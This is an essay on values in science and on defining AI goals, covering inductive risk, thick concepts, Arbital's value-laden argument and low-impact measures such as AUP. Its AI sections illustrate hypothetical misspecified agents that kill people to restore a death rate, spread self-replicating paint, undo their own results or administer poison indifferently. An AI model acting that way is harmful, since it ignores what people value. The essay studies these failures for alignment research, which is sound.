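# Value-laden concepts, the value-free ideal and the definition of AI goals

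## Values in accepting a scientific claim: Rudner, Hempel and Douglas

The value-free ideal is the principle in the philosophy of science that moral, social and political values should play no part in judging whether the evidence supports a scientific claim. Philosophers have argued over it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly by asking what a scientist does in accepting a hypothesis that the evidence cannot prove. A separate, newer question is whether some concepts already contain values, so that nobody can apply them without knowing what people care about. This matters when specifying a goal for an artificial intelligence (AI), because "keep side effects small" and "do no harm" look like plain descriptions until someone tries to define them. Both questions concern where a value judgment enters what looks like a factual one.

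Philosophers usually distinguish epistemic values, such as accuracy and scope, which serve the search for truth, from non-epistemic values, which are moral, social and political. The value-free ideal excludes only non-epistemic values, and only from part of a scientist's work. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) explains that philosophers widely accept non-epistemic values in choosing problems, limiting methods and deciding how to use results. A government may fund cancer research because it cares about the sick, and an ethics board may forbid an informative experiment on people who have not consented. On this view, neither decision bears on whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

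### Rudner's argument from the cost of mistakes

The American philosopher Richard Rudner thought the ideal was wrong but that its critics had argued badly. They had said that having a science at all expresses a value judgment, that scientists must choose among problems, or that scientists are human and bring their preferences into the laboratory. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, granted that defenders had a plausible reply to each. The first two decisions come before the scientific work starts, and the third is a failing that good method should reduce. His own argument concerns the method itself:

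1. A scientist, acting as a scientist, accepts and rejects hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, then, the scientist must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, in the ordinary ethical sense, a mistake would be.

Rudner concluded that scientists, acting as scientists, make value judgments. In his examples from quality control, people need a great deal of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, since a mistake could kill. They need much less before accepting that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had put the question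 in that form.

A little arithmetic makes the fourth premise exact. It is a reconstruction, and Rudner's paper has no such formula. Let *p* be the probability of the hypothesis on the evidence, *a* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *r* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and rejecting has an expected cost of *pr*. Accepting is the cheaper option when

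*p* > *a* / (*a* + *r*).

If passing a poisonous drug is 99 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the probability threshold for accepting that a drug is safe is 99/100, or 0.99. If shipping bad buckles is 4 times as bad as scrapping good ones, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. A probability of 0.9 is therefore enough for the buckle factory to accept its hypothesis but not for the drug company, although the evidence is equally strong in both cases.

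Rudner found the same choice in statistical testing, where a researcher has to pick a significance level before a result can count for or against a hypothesis. At a 5 per cent level, the test will wrongly report an effect about one time in twenty when there is none. The significance level is not the *p* of the formula, though it serves a similar purpose. According to a textbook he quoted, the common levels had become customary without any rigid theoretical justification.

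Rudner's claim was about what any adequate account of scientific method must include. He left the description of how scientists actually behave to sociology and psychology. He argued that when scientists make these judgments unconsciously, they leave part of their method uncontrolled, so objectivity requires them to work out and be open about which value judgments they are making, and even which they ought to make.

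### Jeffrey, Levi and what "accepting" means

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey agrees that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments, and concludes that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The hypothesis does not specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and a probability high enough for the monkeys could be too low for the children. In that case, a scientist who announces "accepted" or "rejected" gives the wrong verdict for either the physician or the veterinarian. Always using the strictest standard does not help, because the verdict is then wrong for every less risky use. The problem is worse with a law of nature, which people may rely on in any number of decisions with different stakes. Jeffrey proposes that the scientist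 report a single probability and let each user decide.

Jeffrey gave the users a rule for deciding how to act, the Bayes criterion. It combines probabilities with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. The rational act is the one with the highest expected utility. For example, someone might think the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as not, and be able to win or lose a dollar by betting that it will. Betting has an expected utility of 4 − 1 = 3 (in relative units) and not betting has 0, so they should bet. The threshold formula above is this criterion rewritten in terms of losses.

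Rudner anticipated the objection. He answered that determining that a hypothesis has probability *p* means accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is *p*, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgments. Jeffrey replied that it is not scientists' job to accept hypotheses of any kind, including hypotheses about probabilities.

As a point of logic Rudner's answer seems to me-too quickly to turn a degree of confidence into a verdict.

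A person can be fairly confident that it will rain, and bet accordingly, without having accepted any proposition about how confident they are. Some philosophers argue that there is a regress. If the first probability is uncertain, it needs a second, the second needs a third, and at some stage the scientist must accept one. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, follow Henschen (2021) in arguing that the regress stops early in practice. In a well-run study, researchers can put fairly precise bounds on the uncertainty due to random error, and they don't need further probabilities.

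Publishing a probability, however, means asserting it, and whoever does so has decided that the data and the model behind it are good enough. Jeffrey partly conceded this in a footnote. Even in Rudolf Carnap's theory, which makes the degree of confirmation a matter of pure logic, someone has to choose which confirmation function to use, and Carnap called that choice a practical one. So Rudner's answer fails for an ideal reasoner but still partly holds for a working scientist, who has to stop checking at some point. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, similarly concludes that an idealised Bayesian scientist need not make non-epistemic value judgments, but sometimes should.

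In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962), Isaac Levi kept the idea that scientists accept hypotheses, but separated two decisions that Rudner had treated as one: what to believe and how to act. One reason to separate them is that the threshold formula works well as a rule for action but badly as a rule for belief. Suppose that failing to treat a dangerous infection is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. The threshold for "accepting" that the patient is infected is then 1/5, so a doctor who puts the probability at 0.25 should start treatment. But the doctor does not believe that the patient is infected, and should not, since the odds are three to one against it. Levi thought that someone who seeks only the truth still has to choose how cautious to be, but that this choice need not involve ethics.

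### Hempel on support and acceptance

Hempel (1960) asked in *Science and Human Values* whether science can establish value judgments and whether it presupposes them.

On the first question his answer was no. Suppose research showed that permissive upbringing produces happier and more resourceful children than strict upbringing. That would establish a conditional: if parents want such children, permissiveness is the better means. It would not establish that they ought to want them. To show that more knowledge cannot close the gap, Hempel borrowed a figure from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, a demon who knows the complete present state of the universe and all its laws and can calculate the whole future. Someone with a moral choice to make consults the demon. The demon describes every consequence of every option, however remote, and has then given all the help that a perfect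 science could give. Which set of consequences is best remains for the person to decide. (Hempel admitted to cheating a little, since in so deterministic a world the demon would also know which option the person was going to take.)

Hempel found that real decisions, which involve uncertainty, require values both to assign utilities and to choose a decision rule. The choice of rule matters because maximising expected utility, guarding against the worst outcome and aiming for the best can each lead to a different act on the same facts. The threshold formula assumes that the rule is to maximise expected utility.

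On the second question Hempel distinguished support from acceptance. A scientist who argues that a belt of radiation surrounds the earth may cite rocket measurements and established theory. If the scientist adds that it is good to find out the truth, the addition does nothing for the hypothesis or against it. Values give a hypothesis no support. But science also needs rules of acceptance, which fix how much support is enough, and any such rule has four possible outcomes:

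| | The hypothesis is true | The hypothesis is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The scientist accepts it** | correct | error |
| **The scientist rejects it** | error | correct |

Hempel called the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk". He argued that nobody can judge a rule for accepting hypotheses without first assigning values to all four outcomes, the two errors and the two correct decisions. In industrial quality control, these values may be sums of money. In pure research, with no application in view, they reflect the goals of science, which he described as an increasingly reliable, extensive and systematic body of information. If people wanted an emotionally reassuring picture of the world instead, insisting on a close fit with the evidence would make no sense.

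A defender of the value-free ideal can accept Hempel's account of pure research, because the goals he lists are epistemic and the ideal never excluded epistemic values. But his account leaves the ideal open to objection in research whose errors hurt people.

### Douglas and the dioxin studies

In 1982, the philosopher Ernan McMullin proposed leaving the weighing of harms to whoever applies the research. Douglas objects that scientists carry authority, so people act on what they affirm, and that scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of being wrong. She also objects that scientists run inductive risks long before they accept or reject a theory, in choices that no public official sees. Hempel had looked only at the final step, but Douglas finds the same risk in choosing a method, describing the data and interpreting them.

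Douglas limits how values may influence science by distinguishing a direct role from an indirect one. In a direct role, a value is itself the reason for a choice. For example, experimenting on people without their consent is wrong because of what it does to them, however accurate the results. In an indirect role, a value helps determine how much risk of error is tolerable, which matters only because there is uncertainty. Douglas allows non-epistemic values a direct role in decisions such as what to study and which methods to use, but only an indirect role in assessing evidence and accepting claims, so wanting a chemical to be safe is never a reason to conclude that it is.

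Douglas's cases come from research on whether dioxins, a family of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. The first is a choice of method, the significance level. A strict level reduces false positives, which would make dioxins look more dangerous than they are and burden industry with needless regulation. It also produces more false negatives, which would leave the public with too little protection. Laboratories usually space their doses a factor of ten apart, so a single missed effect can put the "safe" dose at least ten times too high. Larger samples reduce both errors, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

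The most telling case concerns the description of data. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of female rats that had received dioxin for two years, and regulators came to rely on it heavily. Pathologists read the liver slides at least three times. The slides were the same each time, and only the classification changed. The counts of livers with tumours, out of those examined, were:

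| Daily dose (nanograms per kg of body weight) | 1978, Kociba's team | 1980, Robert Squire for the US Environmental Protection Agency | 1990, seven pathologists for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (controls) | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

At the middle dose, the 1980 count is three times the 1990 count. The seven pathologists of 1990 could not agree, so they settled the classification by majority vote. Their lower figures contributed to looser regulation in Maine.

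The regulator's reader found the highest tumour rates in the table and the industry's panel the lowest, but the panel also used a revised classification system, so the counts alone cannot show that anyone's interests affected what they saw. In all three readings, tumours rise significantly at the two higher doses but not at the lowest, though the size of the effect differs. Douglas's point is about borderline lesions. A pathologist who calls them all harmless will miss some cancers, and one who calls them all tumours will raise false alarms. If the slide does not settle the matter, the pathologist has to risk one error or the other, and both have foreseeable bad consequences for other people.

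Hiding the doses from the pathologists, so that they judge every group equally strictly or leniently, preserves the differences between groups only if borderline cases are spread evenly. Here they clustered at the higher doses. Those livers also showed visible signs of poisoning, so an expert could recognize the higher-dose slides. The difference between the middle-dose rate and the control rate was about 30 percentage points in 1978, 35 in 1980 and 16 in 1990.

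This case also supports Rudner's answer to Jeffrey better than Rudner did. Any probability the scientist gives the regulator depends on the lesion counts, which someone has already settled by judgment. A defender of Jeffrey can reply that the pathologists could report two totals, one including every borderline lesion and one including none. That would be an improvement, but I doubt it would work at every point in a study, because a study contains many such judgments and the range of possible answers would widen quickly.

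Interpretation is Douglas's third stage. Toxicologists disagreed over whether dioxin, like most poisons, has a threshold, a dose below which it causes no cancer at all. Radiation can in principle start a cancer at any dose, because a single hit can produce a mutant cell. Dioxin appears to promote cancers that something else has started, so neither model obviously applies. In the 1990 reading, 8 of the 9 livers with tumours at the middle dose and all of those at the highest dose showed acute damage, which suggests that the tumours were a by-product of poisoning and that a threshold exists. But a group of 50 rats cannot reveal an effect that occurs in one animal in a hundred, and such an effect would matter a great deal across millions of people. Countries that assumed a threshold set permitted levels about 100 times higher than those that did not, such as the United States.

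Douglas limits the claim in two ways. When the chance of error is negligible, its consequences hardly matter. Some research, such as work on the coherence of atom beams, also has no foreseeable effects outside its own field, so scientists who do it need not consider non-epistemic values.

### The current dispute

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas goes further, arguing that value-free science is unacceptable in research that informs public policy, even where it is attainable. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports a near consensus among philosophers who work on science and values that the ideal is untenable, and argues that most recent defences of it fail. In *The validity of the argument from inductive risk*, Brown and Stegenga (2024) found that what they consider the best reconstruction of the argument is invalid, but that a small amendment makes it valid. The remaining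 critics reject its premises.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç reject the claims that science's own standards cannot fix a threshold of evidence without being arbitrary and that social values may properly fill the gap. Particle physics uses a far stricter significance level than psychology, but they attribute such differences between fields to typical sample sizes and to how many of the hypotheses under test are likely to be true. Within a field, researchers with opposed politics use the same level, such as 5 per cent. This lets them compare and combine results, which would become difficult if everyone adjusted the level to the stakes. Social values also do not make the threshold any less arbitrary. If researchers studying whether a drug causes breast cancer relax the level from 0.05 to 0.09 because they think a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, they still have to explain why a p-value of 0.0899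 counts and one of 0.0901 does not.

The last point is right, but Rudner's argument does not need an exact line, only one that should be stricter for drugs than for buckles. The case for shared standards is stronger, and it counts against letting each scientist pick a personal threshold. It applies less to the liver slides, where the pathologists had no agreed number for classifying a borderline lesion. Uygun Tunç and Tunç would rely on blinding, replication and criticism by other researchers to catch errors of that kind, and the later readings of the slides were attempts at such a check.

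A revised version of *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (Uygun Tunc and Tunc, 2025) presents value-freedom as an ideal for how a whole scientific community controls error over the long run. This is easier to defend than a rule for every judgment each scientist makes, but it leaves open what a pathologist should do with a doubtful slide when a regulator, like those in Maine, will act on the reading long before the community has finished correcting it.

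## What makes a concept value-laden

The pathologists who read the dioxin slides disagreed over which lesions counted as tumours, but they could all treat "tumour" as a descriptive word. "Cruel" and "deceitful" are harder to classify, because people use them both to report what someone did and to condemn it. Some thinkers have concluded that social science can never be free of values, because social scientists cannot do without such words. In *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, the philosopher Ernest Nagel quotes one of them, who argued that a strictly factual account of a concentration camp, with no mention of cruelty, would be "a bitter satire".

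### Nagel on anemia and cruelty

Nagel replied that "value judgment" has two meanings, and he illustrated them with anemia. An anemic animal has fewer red blood cells than normal, so it is worse at keeping its temperature steady. The normal number varies with age and altitude, so an investigator has to judge whether a given animal counts as anemic. Nagel called this a characterizing judgment, an estimate of how far some recognised condition is present in a particular case. An appraising judgment, such as the judgment that anemia is a bad condition to be in, expresses approval or disapproval. Nobody can consistently deplore an animal's anemia without first judging that the animal is anemic, but a physiologist can make that judgment and have no view about whether anemia is bad.

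Nagel thought the same holds for "cruel". He granted that people who use the word normally describe and appraise at once, and that separating the two is often difficult and inconvenient. But physicists also do both when they call a clock inaccurate or a pump inefficient. He thought these difficulties were practical and gave no good reason to think the two judgments are inseparable in principle.

Anemia is a favourable example for Nagel because a physiologist can count blood cells, so it is clear what remains of the concept without the disapproval. He never specifies what would remain of "cruel", and later philosophers argued that nobody could.

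### Could an outsider learn to use "cruel"?

In 1985 the British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the name "thick" to concepts that combine evaluation with a good deal of description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "cruel", "generous" and "lewd" as examples, and contrasts them with thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong", which contain little description. One natural analysis splits a thick concept into a description, which determines what the word applies to, and an added attitude towards those things. The English moral philosopher R. M. Hare defended an analysis of this kind.

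John McDowell attacked it in 1981 by imagining an outsider to a moral community. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* (2016) sets out his argument with the word "chaste":

1. If a description alone determines what "chaste" applies to, then someone with no grasp of the point of the community's sexual morality could learn to apply the word correctly to new cases.
2. No such person could.
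3. So a description alone does not determine it.

McDowell accepted that an outsider could predict how the community uses the word without sharing its admiration for chastity. He was arguing against the idea that an observer could do this without even trying to make sense of that admiration. Williams agreed that an anthropologist need not share the values behind the word, but thought they would have to grasp its evaluative point in imagination to predict its use.

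The philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2002), supports the second premise by testing "causing deep suffering" as a description of "cruel". The description is too broad, because surgeons caused great pain before anesthetics but were not normally being cruel. It is also too narrow, because someone who debauches a young person to stop them fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. Putnam also doubts that the description is free of evaluation, since "suffering" does not just mean pain. In *Objectivity and the Science/Ethics Distinction* he concludes that a speaker must be able to identify in imagination with the interests behind a word like "cruel" to apply it to new cases as a sophisticated speaker would.

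The failure of one description does not prove that all of them fail. Hare thought that a person who cares nothing for kindness could still notice which qualities other people call kind, and predict that they would call someone with very similar qualities kind too. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, objects that this assumes kind people resemble one another in some way an observer could pick out in purely descriptive terms, which McDowell denies. Blomberg finds that the two sides' intuitions conflict and do not settle the dispute. He puts the burden of proof on Hare, who needs every thick concept to have such a pattern, while his opponents need only one exception. But he also thinks that McDowell's side has yet to explain how grasping an evaluation in imagination differs from accepting it.

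Hare's reply is stronger if the outsider can learn the pattern without being able to state it. Blomberg cites Jonathan Dancy, who argued that connectionist models (networks that learn from examples) show how someone might master a concept whose instances share no descriptive feature. A description that applies to the same things as a word also need not be part of the word's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "water" and "H2O", which apply to the same stuff, though people needed empirical work to discover this. An outsider might similarly discover a pattern in the use of "lewd" that no insider could put into words.

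Other critics think the argument proves less than is often assumed. Elijah Millgram doubts that anyone has ever made it. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* traces the lack of a common description to general factors that are not specific to evaluation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the conclusion does not show that description and evaluation are inseparable, because the evaluative part may help determine what the word applies to. If "chaste" meant something like "morally good in sexual matters", it would have two separable parts, but an outsider with no idea of moral goodness would still misapply it.

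Hare's outsider could probably succeed, but only by learning more than Hare's description of the case suggests. It is much easier to predict that people will call a sadist cruel, but not a surgeon, if the outsider knows what they mind about being hurt and that they mind it less from someone trying to save them. An outsider who has learned this knows much about the community's values without having adopted any of them. So the thick-concept argument gives some reason to think that applying "cruel" to new cases requires information about values, but it does not show that whoever applies the word must hold those values.

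### The Arbital definition and argument

Arbital's *Value-laden* is about what an artificial agent would need to know to apply a human category. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, and an index of the archived site lists the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as the article's author. LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* dates the site's writing on AI alignment to about 2015–2017.

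Arbital defines a category as value-laden if an agent could not reliably apply it "without knowing lots of complicated information about human goals and desires". Being value-laden is different from being thick. An ethnic slur for Germans expresses contempt, but anyone who knows which people are German knows whom it applies to, so it is evaluative without being value-laden. "Adequate" expresses no strong feeling, but it can be impossible to apply without knowing what people want.

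Yudkowsky's argument has four steps:

1. An agent could have any of an unlimited number of utility functions, and these can depend on entirely different features of the world.
2. Facts about the world do not single out the human one.
3. A boundary that depends on human values may take a long message to describe exactly, even in a language rich enough to describe the world.
4. An agent that predicts the world very well may therefore misplace the boundary after learning from few or incomplete examples.

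The first step relies on the orthogonality thesis, the view that an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. Thinking harder would not lead agents with different goals to adopt the same one, because each generally prefers to keep the goal it has.

The second step is right in the sense that Hempel's demon, who knew every consequence of every choice, still could not say which was best. But the demon would also know what people value, since that is a fact about people. Yudkowsky's contrast is with biological data, which could reveal what a substance does to the body but not how people feel about it. Data on what people say and choose can reveal some of this, and an agent that predicted human behaviour well would have to learn a good deal about human wants. However, those facts cannot make the agent use human wants, rather than some other standard, when it draws the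 boundary.

The third step concerns algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program or message that specifies something exactly. For the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, "the even numbers" is a short message that picks out 500 of them. If a coin is tossed for each number and only those that come up heads are kept, the resulting set will almost certainly follow no rule, so the message has to give a yes or no for every number, which takes about 1,000 bits. "All of them" is very short, although it includes everything in the coin-toss set. Arbital makes the same point by saying that a library of every possible book contains less information than a library with just one book.

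The length also depends on the language. If a language has a word for "prime", then "the primes" is a short message. Otherwise, the sender has to explain what a prime is. Yudkowsky assumes an agent whose language already has words for the organs and chemicals of the body, and argues that an exact description of which changes people would consider bad might still be very long. People tend to underestimate this because their values are already built into them, so "bad" seems simple to them, just as a one-word command seems simple to a programmer who never looks at the code it runs.

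One could object that an agent with a good model of people might already have something like a word for "what people would mind", so the message could be short. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* makes the complexity claim about an AI that has to do right "without further looking at humans", so its makers must give it everything it needs before they finish it. Without that condition, a brief instruction that refers to people's wishes might be enough, and most of the complexity could stay in the people rather than in the instruction. The difficulty would then be making sure that the agent's word refers to what its makers meant.

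The coin-toss set also illustrates the fourth step. Suppose a learner sees 20 of the 1,000 numbers, each with the correct label. Each of the other 980 could be in the set or out of it, so 2⁹⁸⁰ sets fit the examples, and a learner that chooses the simplest of them should expect to be wrong about half of the remaining numbers. Human values are much more orderly than coin tosses, so a real learner should do far better. Yudkowsky is mainly worried about kinds of case that the examples never covered, where a consideration that made no difference before now determines the answer. Arbital's page doesn't estimate how long the message would be, so the argument shows that a good predictor could misplace the boundary, but not how often it would.

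### Poison and the adequate simulation

An agent could not learn what "poison" means from biology alone if, as Yudkowsky suggests, it means something like "a substance which, if administered to a human, produces low utility". Two people might agree about everything a bottle of vodka will do, including the drunkenness, the hangover and the long-term risk to the liver, and still disagree about whether it is poison. No further measurement would settle this, because they disagree about how bad those effects are and whether the pleasure of drinking makes up for them.

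Nagel could answer that toxicologists are free to define a poison as anything that kills below a certain dose, which makes the concept as factual as anemia. That is true, and for many purposes such a definition is best. But a programmer who tells an AI not to give people poison wants to keep them from harm, and the factual definition only partly serves that purpose. It could forbid chemotherapy drugs, which patients take willingly even though they are often highly toxic. It would also permit a drug that left people permanently apathetic without killing anyone. Each exception the programmer adds to fix this brings back some of the values that the definition was meant to exclude.

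Yudkowsky's other example is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain. It cannot be a requirement that the simulation behave exactly like the original, because a brain is almost certainly chaotic: tiny differences grow until the two diverge, however good the simulation is. Still, nobody would accept one that developed epilepsy or became psychopathic. Yudkowsky proposes that "adequate" means that the expected value of using the simulated brain is within some small amount ε of the expected value of using the biological one. In symbols,

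|E[*V*(simulation)] − E[*V*(brain)]| < ε,

where *V* is how good the results are and E is the average over what might happen. Values enter twice, since *V* determines which differences matter and ε determines how much loss is tolerable. Simply counting differences would not work. One simulation might depart from the original in a thousand ways that nobody minds, such as its choice of greeting, while another matches it almost everywhere and is psychotic.

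Yudkowsky suggests that it might be simpler to list a broad range of brain properties and require that the simulation not change what we expect of any of them. This would reject some harmless simulations, which may be acceptable. The list could be much simpler than an exact account of what matters, but someone would still need to know what people care about to check that it left out nothing important.

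### Uncertain evidence, unclear boundaries and indifferent agents

Rudner asked how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, whereas Yudkowsky asks where the boundary of a category lies. More information helps much more with Rudner's question than with Yudkowsky's. Hempel's demon cannot be wrong about what the vodka will do, so it does not need Rudner's threshold, but the two drinkers can still argue about the word. Conversely, a toxicologist who has fixed an exact lethal dose has settled the boundary but must still decide how many tests a batch of medicine should pass.

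Calling a simulation "adequate" raises both questions. Suppose that engineers have agreed on *V* and ε, and that their tests make it 95 per cent likely that a simulation falls within the limit. If running a defective mind would be 99 times as bad as discarding a sound one, then by Rudner's reasoning they need 99 per cent and should not run it. Choosing a larger ε would change the claim being tested, and probably make it more than 95 per cent likely. Changing their view of how bad each mistake would be, on the other hand, would change the probability they need. Someone who asks only whether the simulation is "good enough" could mean either question, and engineers who relaxed ε because testing was expensive would have confused the two.

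Three claims about values are also easy to confuse: that a definition refers to values, that those values are complex, and that an agent that knows those values will act on them. None of them implies the next. "Too heavy for Alice to want to carry" refers to what Alice wants, but applying it may only require knowing a single weight. Complexity does not require values either, since the coin-toss set takes a long message to describe and nobody cares about its members. Under Arbital's definition, a category is value-laden only if the first two claims are both true of it.

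The most dangerous assumption is that an agent that knows an act is bad will avoid it. Yudkowsky notes that an AI could correctly predict every effect of a poison and still have no objection to administering it, unless it already had a preference against those effects. Putnam makes the same point about people, who may know that an act is cruel, or even evil, and not be moved to refrain from it. He discusses a story Hare used about a schoolboy who hits a classmate who has spat in his face. The teacher calls this rude, and the boy later agrees, with a grin. Hare inferred that the boy was only describing what he had done. Putnam thinks the boy could also have been admitting that rudeness is a real fault, but thought his classmate deserved it. On either reading, the boy applies the word correctly without being sorry for what he did.

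These failures need different remedies. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone asks a wish-granting machine to get their mother out of a building, and an explosion throws her body out. The wish did not specify that she should be alive, and a fuller description, or more examples of what counts as a rescue, might have prevented this. Better examples would not stop a poisoner who already knows exactly which substances are poisonous.

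## Low impact: can side effects be measured without human values?

One way to deal with a value-laden concept is to replace it with a simpler one. Arbital suggests doing this for an AI's side effects. It treats "bad impact" and "important impact" as value-laden, but plain "impact", meaning any change, might not be. It therefore proposes telling the AI to cause as few side effects of any kind as it can, and to check the remaining ones with its human operators.

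A broader category can be simpler, as "all of them" was simpler than the coin-toss set, but avoiding everything in it can rule out safe or necessary actions. A rectangle around an island on a chart takes only four numbers to specify, and a captain who stays outside it will never hit the coast. But the captain will also avoid a lot of safe water and can't deliver anything to the island. Most of the trouble with impact measures, which are formulas for how much an agent's action changes the world, comes from tasks that require some of the impact the agent is meant to avoid, as a delivery requires landing on the island.

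### The cancer cure

In Arbital's example, an AI is looking for a cure for cancer. Raising a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5 per cent probably doesn't matter much. Raising serotonin by 5 per cent matters a great deal if it noticeably changes the patient's emotional state. Suppose that one cure does the first and another does the second, and that the AI uses a simple penalty:

penalty = Σ *wᵢ* · |*xᵢ*′ − *xᵢ*| / *xᵢ*

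Here *xᵢ* is the level of some chemical without the cure, *xᵢ*′ is its level with the cure, and *wᵢ* is a weight. If every weight is 1, both cures score 0.05 and the AI has no reason to prefer either. If serotonin has a weight of 20, the second cure scores 1.00 and the AI chooses the first. That is the right choice, but the weight of 20 had to come from someone who knew that patients care more about their moods than about an obscure hormone.

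Equal weights are not neutral either. If the AI lists the thyroid's two main hormones as well as the thyroid itself, it could count one disturbance of the gland three times. A third cure that changes nothing else in the body would score 0 whatever the weights are. Unweighted impact therefore works when the AI can avoid nearly every side effect, but fails when it has to choose between them. Asking the operators helps with that choice because they supply the missing weights.

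### Counting changes and measuring distance

Yudkowsky tried to define impact more exactly and found problems with each attempt. The obvious definition, the number of variables an action affects, fails because every action eventually has a slight effect on almost everything. Even switching a transistor does, because it moves electrons. All actions then get the same maximum penalty, which leaves their order unchanged, so the AI behaves as if it had no penalty. Testing might not reveal this, because an AI with a crude model of the world would predict that most of its actions affected very little, and would act cautiously until it learned more physics.

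Another definition adds up the distances between where each atom ends up and where it would have been if the AI had done nothing. This separates small changes from large ones, but a badly written version could return zero once the AI decides that the world is made of quarks rather than atoms. Chaos is a harder problem. If a butterfly can cause a hurricane a year later, any action by the AI also rearranges the future weather, so deliberately sending a hurricane somewhere adds little to the total. Counting only foreseeable effects would deal with the deliberate hurricane, but it might also allow the AI to release poison as long as it didn't know who would get hurt.

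Measuring impact by physical distance also gives the most weight to the heaviest objects. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) retell an example in which an AI realises that it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. By this measure, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that a meaningful measure has to depend on which changes humans care about. The example rules out measures based on mass, but a measure could count something else.

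### The pink cars

Yudkowsky also imagines telling an AI to paint all cars pink. People will notice that their cars are pink, and nobody wants the AI to prevent this by interfering with their eyesight. Similarly, a cure for cancer lowers the death rate, and an AI that tried to keep the world as close as possible to how it would have been without the cure might kill enough people to bring the rate back up.

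Exempting whatever follows from completing the task would not remove the need for human values. Suppose the AI uses paint made of microscopic machines that copy themselves, and they keep copying after the cars are finished. The spread of the paint follows from the completed task just as much as people noticing the painted cars does. People are happy with the noticing but would be horrified by the spread, so an AI that has to tell the two apart is back to avoiding *bad* impact.

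Yudkowsky looked for a way to draw this line without values. Most ways of painting cars pink lead to people noticing, and very few lead to runaway paint, so perhaps the AI should aim for consequences that are typical of the task. But he pointed out that someone who asks an AI to shut down a nuclear plant wants as little radioactivity released as possible, not a typical amount.

He thought the idea could still be useful. A task may have only a few welcome consequences, which the operators could list before telling the AI to minimise all its other effects. For the cancer cure, the list might include patients feeling healthier and more people being alive and using resources. Every item on the list is a value judgment, but a short list is much easier to write than a full account of human values.

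### Choosing a baseline

A measure of change also needs a baseline, the outcome with which the AI compares its own. Researchers have mainly considered three, and each can lead to bad behaviour:

| Baseline | What the AI compares its result with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the AI began | The AI stops changes it did not cause, such as someone eating a sandwich |
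| Inaction | The world as it would be if the AI had never acted | The AI saves a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the AI did nothing from this point on | A self-driving car compares steering round a bend with letting go of the wheel, which would cause a crash |

Putting things back is sometimes right. Naiff and Goel point out that a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it before leaving. This robot and the one with the vase both restore the world to how it would otherwise have been, but only the robot with the door should do so. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing what people want from vases and doors.

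### Turner's requirements and his measure

In 2018 the AI researcher Alex Turner listed what a good impact measure should do. It should work with any goal and any way of representing the world, penalise changes in proportion to their size and irreversibility, and give the AI no reason to put the vase back. It should also be value-agnostic, meaning that it uses no information about what humans value, and Turner quoted Arbital's definition of "value-laden" to explain what to avoid. His main reason was that people want an impact measure as a safeguard in case they fail to teach an AI their values, and a measure that depends on the same teaching can fail along with it.

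Turner later added a note saying he no longer endorsed this way of grading measures. He had come to think that impact is mainly about people's ability to get what they want, and only indirectly about how much the world changes.

His own measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), already concerned abilities, though they were the AI's. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the AI a main task and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Before acting, the AI estimates how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal afterwards, and compares this with how well it could do so if it did nothing at that step. Its reward becomes

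*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σ|*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

where *R* is the main reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, *Qᵢ* is how well the AI could then do at auxiliary goal *i*, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets how heavily impact counts.

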